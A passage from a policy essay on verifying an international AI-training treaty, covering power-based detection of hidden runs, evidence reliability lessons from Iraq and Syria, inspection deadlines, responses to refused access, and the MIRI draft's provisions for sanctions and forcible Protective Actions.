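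Experiments can replace some of the guesses. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a data centre's power readings can reveal training that the operator tries to disguise. It uses an anytime-valid test, a statistical method whose promised false-alarm rate holds however often inspectors check the readings. The test caught most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise the researchers found escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model. On 10,000 H100s, a run that normally takes three days would take nearly six. An operator might still invent a better disguise, and the result doesn't apply to a warehouse without a power meter.

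The 70% must also apply to the place where the state would hide the work. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a verification system is about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest check is. If inspectors catch 95% of runs hidden at declared sites and 30% of those hidden elsewhere, the council should base its estimate on the 30%.

### Curveball

Before the Iraq War, the American government treated evidence that came mostly from one source as if it came from several. On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons and that four sources had described them. Nearly all the detail came from one man, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany.

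German intelligence interviewed Curveball in 2000 and 2001 and passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which turned them into almost 100 reports. The Germans mostly kept American officers away from him. In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies drew on his claims in a joint estimate, which politicians went on to cite. By then his story had appeared in so many official documents that it looked much better supported than it was.

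The other three sources added little. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts went on using it. After the invasion, searchers found no mobile laboratories. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that Curveball had made up his account, and he admitted this to the Guardian in 2011.

If each informant is four times as likely to report a laboratory when one exists as when none does, reports from four independent informants would raise the probability that the laboratory exists from 5% to 93%, while four reports that all trace back to one person would raise it only to 17%.

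UN inspectors also made more than 700 inspections in Iraq between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no active weapons programme. American officials tended to attribute this to Iraq's skill at hiding things. That was possible, but if every clean inspection is taken as a sign of better concealment, no number of clean inspections could ever prove the officials wrong. The inspections should have lowered their confidence at least somewhat.

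An AI inspectorate could require governments to give each informant a permanent number, so that ten reports from one engineer would not look like reports from ten engineers. The number need not reveal the engineer's name. These numbers would not help if the engineer talked to two governments, unless both governments let a few trusted staff compare their informants' identities. Even without such a system, the council could follow the International Court of Justice, which treats material from a single source with caution.

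### Keeping evidence reliable

A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, from the moment someone collected it until an expert examined it. Without one, the accused state can say that somebody swapped or altered the evidence on the way. Russia made this claim about the samples from Khan Shaykhun.

For chips, the chain of custody should begin long before any dispute. Article V of the MIRI draft would require states to update their registers of clusters, including serial numbers where available, at least every 90 days. States would also have to give the inspectorate 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the inspectorate could watch the move and demand chain-of-custody records. A broken chip would count as working until the inspectorate certified its destruction. Under these rules, a shortfall of chips would be stronger evidence of a violation, because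 the state could no longer blame it on unrecorded sales or scrapped chips.

At a suspected site, inspectors should photograph each chip where they find it, record its serial number and seal it in a tamper-evident bag. For computer logs, an inspector could copy the drive while both sides watch, and both could sign the copy's hash. Each side would keep an identical copy, so two laboratories could check each other's work without having to divide a sample, as chemists do. Even a perfect chain of custody can't correct false entries that the operator wrote before the inspectors arrived.

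Documents from another government need different checks, because that government may want a particular verdict. The International Court of Justice is cautious about material prepared specially for the case. It prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it pays particular attention to reliable evidence from people who acknowledge facts that hurt their own state. If the United States accused China of a violation, a cooling company's invoice from two years ago would be stronger evidence than a summary the US government wrote last week, and a Chinese official's admission would be stronger evidence than an American official's claim.

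Inspectors should ask for the original file rather than a printout. Many mail servers add a digital signature to each message they send, which can show that an email came from a company's server and that nobody has changed it since. Inspectors can also ask the cooling company for its own copy of the invoice. A document is most convincing when inspectors later confirm a detail in it that its supplier could not easily have known or arranged, such as the serial numbers of chips they find.

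A report can be useful evidence even if some of its sources are anonymous. The court gained "substantial assistance" from a UN report on Srebrenica that relied partly on unnamed witnesses and confidential information, because the report was prepared independently and carefully from many kinds of sources. This is encouraging for an inspectorate that has to protect informants, though the UN had far more access to witnesses than inspectors could expect in a hostile state.

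A government may also have broken the law to get its evidence. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the British navy swept the minefield without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence before anyone could remove them. The International Court of Justice ruled unanimously that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still relied on what the navy had found. An AI treaty should settle whether the council may use logs that one government has stolen from another's data centre. Excluding them would discourage hacking, but it could also force the council to ignore the only good evidence of a banned run.

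### When inspectors disagree

International courts publish their judges' disagreements, so readers can weigh the objections against the majority's reasoning. In the Corfu Channel case, for example, Judge Zoričić objected that nobody knew on what date or in what weather the mines had been laid, and that the lookout post in the experts' test was 2,000 metres from the nearest mine.

The OPCW didn't publish its staff's disagreements over Douma, and they leaked. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019), an analysis on a Middle East blog, argues that the documents disprove a whistleblower's claim that the organisation had doctored a draft report. The documents do confirm a dispute with one employee, whom the OPCW eventually suspended and escorted from the office. Russia might have exploited the disagreement anyway, but publishing the objection with a detailed reply would have looked less like a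 cover-up.

Dissent can also be a warning that the majority is wrong. The American estimate of October 2002 said that Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about enrichment, thought the tubes were probably for something else, and the tubes turned out to be for ordinary rockets. The public version of the estimate said only that some specialists disagreed, without identifying them.

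An AI inspectorate could let any inspector attach a dissent to the team's report and require the team leader to answer it. A suspected state might pressure its own citizens on the staff to object, so the rules should require dissenters to point to specific evidence. The council could then judge the objection without guessing at the inspector's motives.

### What a refusal shows

A state that refuses an inspection breaks its promise to allow one, whatever is inside the building. Whether the refusal also shows that the building contains a hidden cluster is a separate question.

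The International Court of Justice has been reluctant to draw conclusions against a state because it withheld evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain cited naval secrecy and refused to hand over its orders to its ships. The court would not conclude from this that the orders had been improper. In the Bosnian case, Serbia refused to release the full text of some documents. The court did not order Serbia to release them, and said only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the court might draw its own conclusions. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, criticised this approach in his dissent.

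The strength of a refusal as evidence depends on how often an innocent state would refuse in the same situation. Suppose the council has seen the chip shortfall and the suspicious building but has no insider's report, so the probability of a violation is 39%. A guilty state would refuse entry 90% of the time. If the building is on a military base, an innocent state might refuse 45% of the time, so a refusal is twice as likely from a guilty state and raises the probability to 56%. If it is an ordinary warehouse, an innocent state might refuse only 9% of the time, so a refusal would be as informative as the insider's report and would raise the probability to 86%.

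A state that refuses a visit can weaken the suspicion this creates by offering other evidence, such as its electricity records or a count of its chips by inspectors from a neutral country. An innocent state with military secrets would have good reason to make such an offer, so rejecting every alternative is more suspicious than rejecting one kind of visit.

Even then, a state may have a reason that outsiders haven't thought of. Iraq obstructed inspectors through much of the 1990s, and many governments concluded that it still had chemical and biological weapons. American investigators later found that it had destroyed most of them in 1991, without keeping proper records. Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have some.

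## Could an investigation finish in time, and what if access is refused?

While the council weighs the evidence about the warehouse in western China, any chips inside can keep training. Two thousand H100s would take about two weeks to finish a banned run of 10^24 FLOP and 35 hours to reach the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Whether inspectors could arrive in time to interrupt a run depends largely on the treaty's deadlines.

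### The deadlines

| System | Before the inspection | Access to the site | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | No vote; the Agency gives notice | 24 hours after notice, or 2 hours if inspectors are already visiting that site | In force |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | The council has 12 hours to stop it | At most 108 hours after the team enters the country | In force, never used |
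| Nuclear-test-ban inspection | The council decides within 96 hours | The team enters the country within 6 days of the request | Not in force |
| 2015 Iran deal | Up to 21 days to settle a dispute | 3 days later, so 24 days in all | Ended |
| MIRI draft | 36 hours to acknowledge a question, 5 days to answer it | 24 hours after the council calls for an inspection | Proposal |

The Iran deal's 24-day limit applied only when Iran and the IAEA disagreed about access to an undeclared site. They had 14 days to settle the matter themselves. A commission of the deal's members then had seven days to recommend a solution, which required five of eight votes, and Iran had three days to comply. Critics complained that Iran could clean up a site in that time. Ernest Moniz, then the US energy secretary, replied that uranium would still leave traces. Chips leave no traces, so that reply would not apply to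 them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host has 36 hours to bring inspectors from the airport to the edge of the site. The two sides may then argue for up to 72 hours about where that edge is, for a total of up to 108 hours. For most declared sites, the host must bring inspectors to the site within 24 hours and let them in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

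The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land, and doesn't have to start recording departing vehicles until 12 hours after they land. So it may have a whole day when nobody has to record what leaves. Even after recording starts, inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site. That rule may be tolerable for drums of nerve agent, but somebody could carry out a trained model in a pocket. The MIRI draft is stricter. Once the council has called for an inspection, foreign officials may watch the site and search any person or vehicle leaving it, if they can get there in time.

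A government that begins by asking questions may wait much longer. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can call for a special session of the whole membership if it still has doubts 60 days after sending a clarification request to the council. It can call for one sooner if it considers the matter urgent, but the warehouse could complete four banned runs in the full 60 days.

### The warehouse against the clock

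Suppose the United States sends China a clarification request on 1 March. Under the MIRI draft, China has to acknowledge it within 36 hours, which is long enough for 2,000 H100s to finish a post-training run at the compute ceiling. China has to answer by 6 March. If the answer is unconvincing and the council approves an inspection on 8 March, inspectors can enter on 9 March, eight days after the request. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the web text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same three deadlines.

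The two days for the council's decision are a guess, because the paper sets no deadline. In the web text, members seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote, but that rule refers to accepting "changes", so it may cover only revisions to the treaty's technical rules. In the paper's two-member council, China could stall the inspection by repeatedly asking for more information, without using a veto.

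The United States could save most of a week by requesting an inspection at once, since the draft doesn't clearly require it to ask China first. If the council decided within a day, inspectors could enter on 3 March. But China would lose its chance to clear up an innocent mistake.

The next table shows how long another government could wait after the start of a 10^24 FLOP run to request inspectors and still have them arrive before the run ends.

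| Chips (H100) | Length of the run | Time to notice, if inspectors need 8 days | Time to notice, if they need 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | None | 21 hours |
| 2,000 | 14 days | 6 days | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 21 days | 27 days |
| 240 | 4 months | 113 days | 119 days |

The operator may finish sooner than the table shows. The table is based on 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic in their own estimates, and an H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. On those assumptions, 2,000 H100s would finish in six days, so the eight-day procedure would always be too slow.

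The clusters that satellites detect most reliably also finish their training runs soonest. Other governments would have almost four months to catch a run on a cluster of 240 chips, but there would be very little for them to see. Catching a run just above MIRI's ceiling before it ends would probably take an informant or luck.

Much larger runs are easier to catch. Even on 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP lasts long enough for an ordinary investigation. Such a run is also more likely to produce a dangerous model. But investigators would have less time as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, developers could match the result of a run that takes 29 days when the treaty is signed in about ten days a year later, and in about three days the year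 after that. The drafters want their ban on algorithm research to prevent this.

### What a late investigation can still achieve

An investigation that finishes too late to stop one training run can still prevent later ones. In a year, 2,000 H100s could complete about 25 runs of 10^24 FLOP, or a single run 25 times that size. If inspectors find the chips after a month, they can stop most of that work.

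Recovering the model is much harder, because its owner may have copies anywhere. Without the hidden chips, the state could still run some copies, though fewer. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone may keep unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for several copies of a 200-gigabyte model. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require more invasive checks. This is a strong reason to investigate quickly, even if the chips will still be there at the end.

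A late investigation may also deter. Let G be what a state gains from a secret run, L what it loses if others expose it, and q the chance of exposure. If the state keeps the model even when caught, cheating is a bad bet when:

q × L > G, or equivalently q > G / L

If a state would lose four times as much from exposure (L) as it would gain from the run (G), a 25% chance of exposure is enough to deter it, whether exposure comes during the run or a year afterwards. But G depends on what the government believes about superintelligence. A government that thinks superintelligence will kill everyone sees nothing to gain from building it and needs little deterring, while one that expects superintelligence to make it supreme may think G is larger than any penalty. L is also uncertain, because other states may not impose the penalty, as happened with Syria.

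### Stopping the work while questions are open

If inspectors can't arrive in time, the treaty could require a suspected site to stop computing until they do. The MIRI draft has some interim measures of this kind, but only for known runs and declared sites. The inspectorate can pause a monitored run that shows worrying abilities. A state that discovers an illegal run on its own territory must report it, and must halt it until the inspectorate approves. Operators must switch off declared chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

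None of these rules would help much with the warehouse while China denies that it holds any chips. The measures in Article XI apply only after the council has found a violation. The treaty could let the head of the inspectorate order a temporary halt as soon as a state makes a credible request for an inspection. The order could lapse after ten days unless the council extended it, much as emergency changes to the FLOP thresholds lapse after thirty days.

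Such an order should stop the computing but leave the power on, to preserve any evidence in the chips' memory. At a declared site, the inspectors' meters would show whether the operator had obeyed. At the warehouse, nobody outside could be sure until inspectors entered, though the electricity company might see the load fall by about 2 megawatts.

The cost of a halt to an innocent owner depends on the size of the site. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, roughly a 2025 price, halting 2,000 of them for eight days costs about $1 million. Halting 100,000 costs $6 million a day, and hospitals might be among the customers who lose service. A rival could also use repeated halts to hurt a competitor. The treaty could limit how many halts each state may request and provide compensation for the owner when inspectors find nothing. The accuser would pay this compensation if it acted in bad faith.

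Slowing the network would be less disruptive. Article VII lets the inspectorate restrict the speed of the links between chips. Scher and colleagues point out that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster links than inference, so a declared site with slower links could keep serving customers while inspectors examined its records. This would be less effective against methods for training one model across distant sites, which already run over slower connections.

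### After a refusal or a finding

If China keeps the warehouse shut for more than 24 hours after the council calls for an inspection, it breaks Article X. Once the council has found a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make China give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. A majority could take these steps under the web text, but China could veto any of them under the paper.

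The United States could still apply pressure. Its inspectors have to approve China's larger training runs, and they could refuse to approve even lawful ones until China opened the warehouse to them. China could block American companies' training runs in the same way, so both countries would lose, but the pressure would be quick and would require neither force nor a vote.

Taking chips away is simple only if the state cooperates. If it doesn't, other members can stop selling it new ones. AI chips typically last only a few years, so this would gradually weaken the state. It would weaken China less than most states, because China makes some of its own chips.

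Either version of the draft would let states take the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. China could therefore block sanctions against itself. The Council has been more willing to punish states without a veto. It imposed sanctions on North Korea after the 2006 nuclear test, even though North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT. North Korea continued to build weapons despite the sanctions.

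The Iran deal contained a way around the veto. If a participant complained that Iran had seriously broken the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help the accuser. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025. Sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China called the step invalid, and Iran did not open its bombed sites. An AI treaty could copy the rule if the great powers agreed to it before any of them was a suspect, but it would not make other states apply the sanctions.

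The accused state could also leave the treaty, as North Korea said in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the departing state must hand over or disable its clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that has just barred inspectors from one warehouse seems unlikely to comply with this much larger demand.

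### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft would let one state sabotage another's AI project by hacking, seize its chip clusters, or destroy them with military force. The target could be a member, a former member or a state that never joined. The attacker may not annex territory or try to change the regime, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression. The web text is almost identical, though *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that the council must report on each action to a conference of all members.

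Scher and colleagues defend the article as central to the treaty. They expect that leaders who understood the danger would use force against a rogue project anyway, and they argue that written rules make the threat clearer and its misuse less likely. Most treaties do not state such threats, but states have carried them out. The drafters cite the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, reportedly by the United States and Israel, and the 2025 air strikes on Iran. They also want to deter a government that thinks superintelligence would benefit it. Sanctions may not deter such a government, but the prospect of losing the chips, and so the expected benefit, might.

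One objection is that the article could permit an attack on weak evidence. Because Article II treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, credible evidence of a post-training run slightly over 10^23 FLOP might satisfy the first condition for an attack. The attacker must normally try measures such as sanctions and diplomacy first, but not in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Because a banned run can end within days, a government could call almost any suspicion time-sensitive. The drafters hope their short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but with 10,000 chips the run would end before the suspect had to answer the first question.

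The article also fits poorly with the law on self-defence. The drafters rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act to stop an attack that is about to happen. Far fewer accept force against a capability that might become dangerous later, and training a model is not itself an armed attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to prevent a future bomb, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter. Members of an AI treaty would arguably have consented to such attacks in advance, although it is doubtful that this consent would hold if the target objected at the time. States that never joined would not have consented, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

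Force may also fail to achieve its aim. Iraq responded to the Osirak strike by expanding its nuclear weapons work in secret. After the 2025 attacks on Iran, inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. Bombing the warehouse would destroy 2,000 chips but not copies of the model stored elsewhere. China, which has nuclear weapons, might also break a promise not to treat the attack as a provocation.

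The draft could reduce the danger by allowing force only after the suspect has refused an inspection. This would delay an attack by about two days on the draft's fastest route. In a council where the suspect has a veto, a vetoed inspection request would have to count as a refusal. Otherwise, the suspect could block the attack by vetoing the inspection. A refusal alone should still not justify a strike, since innocent states may refuse too.
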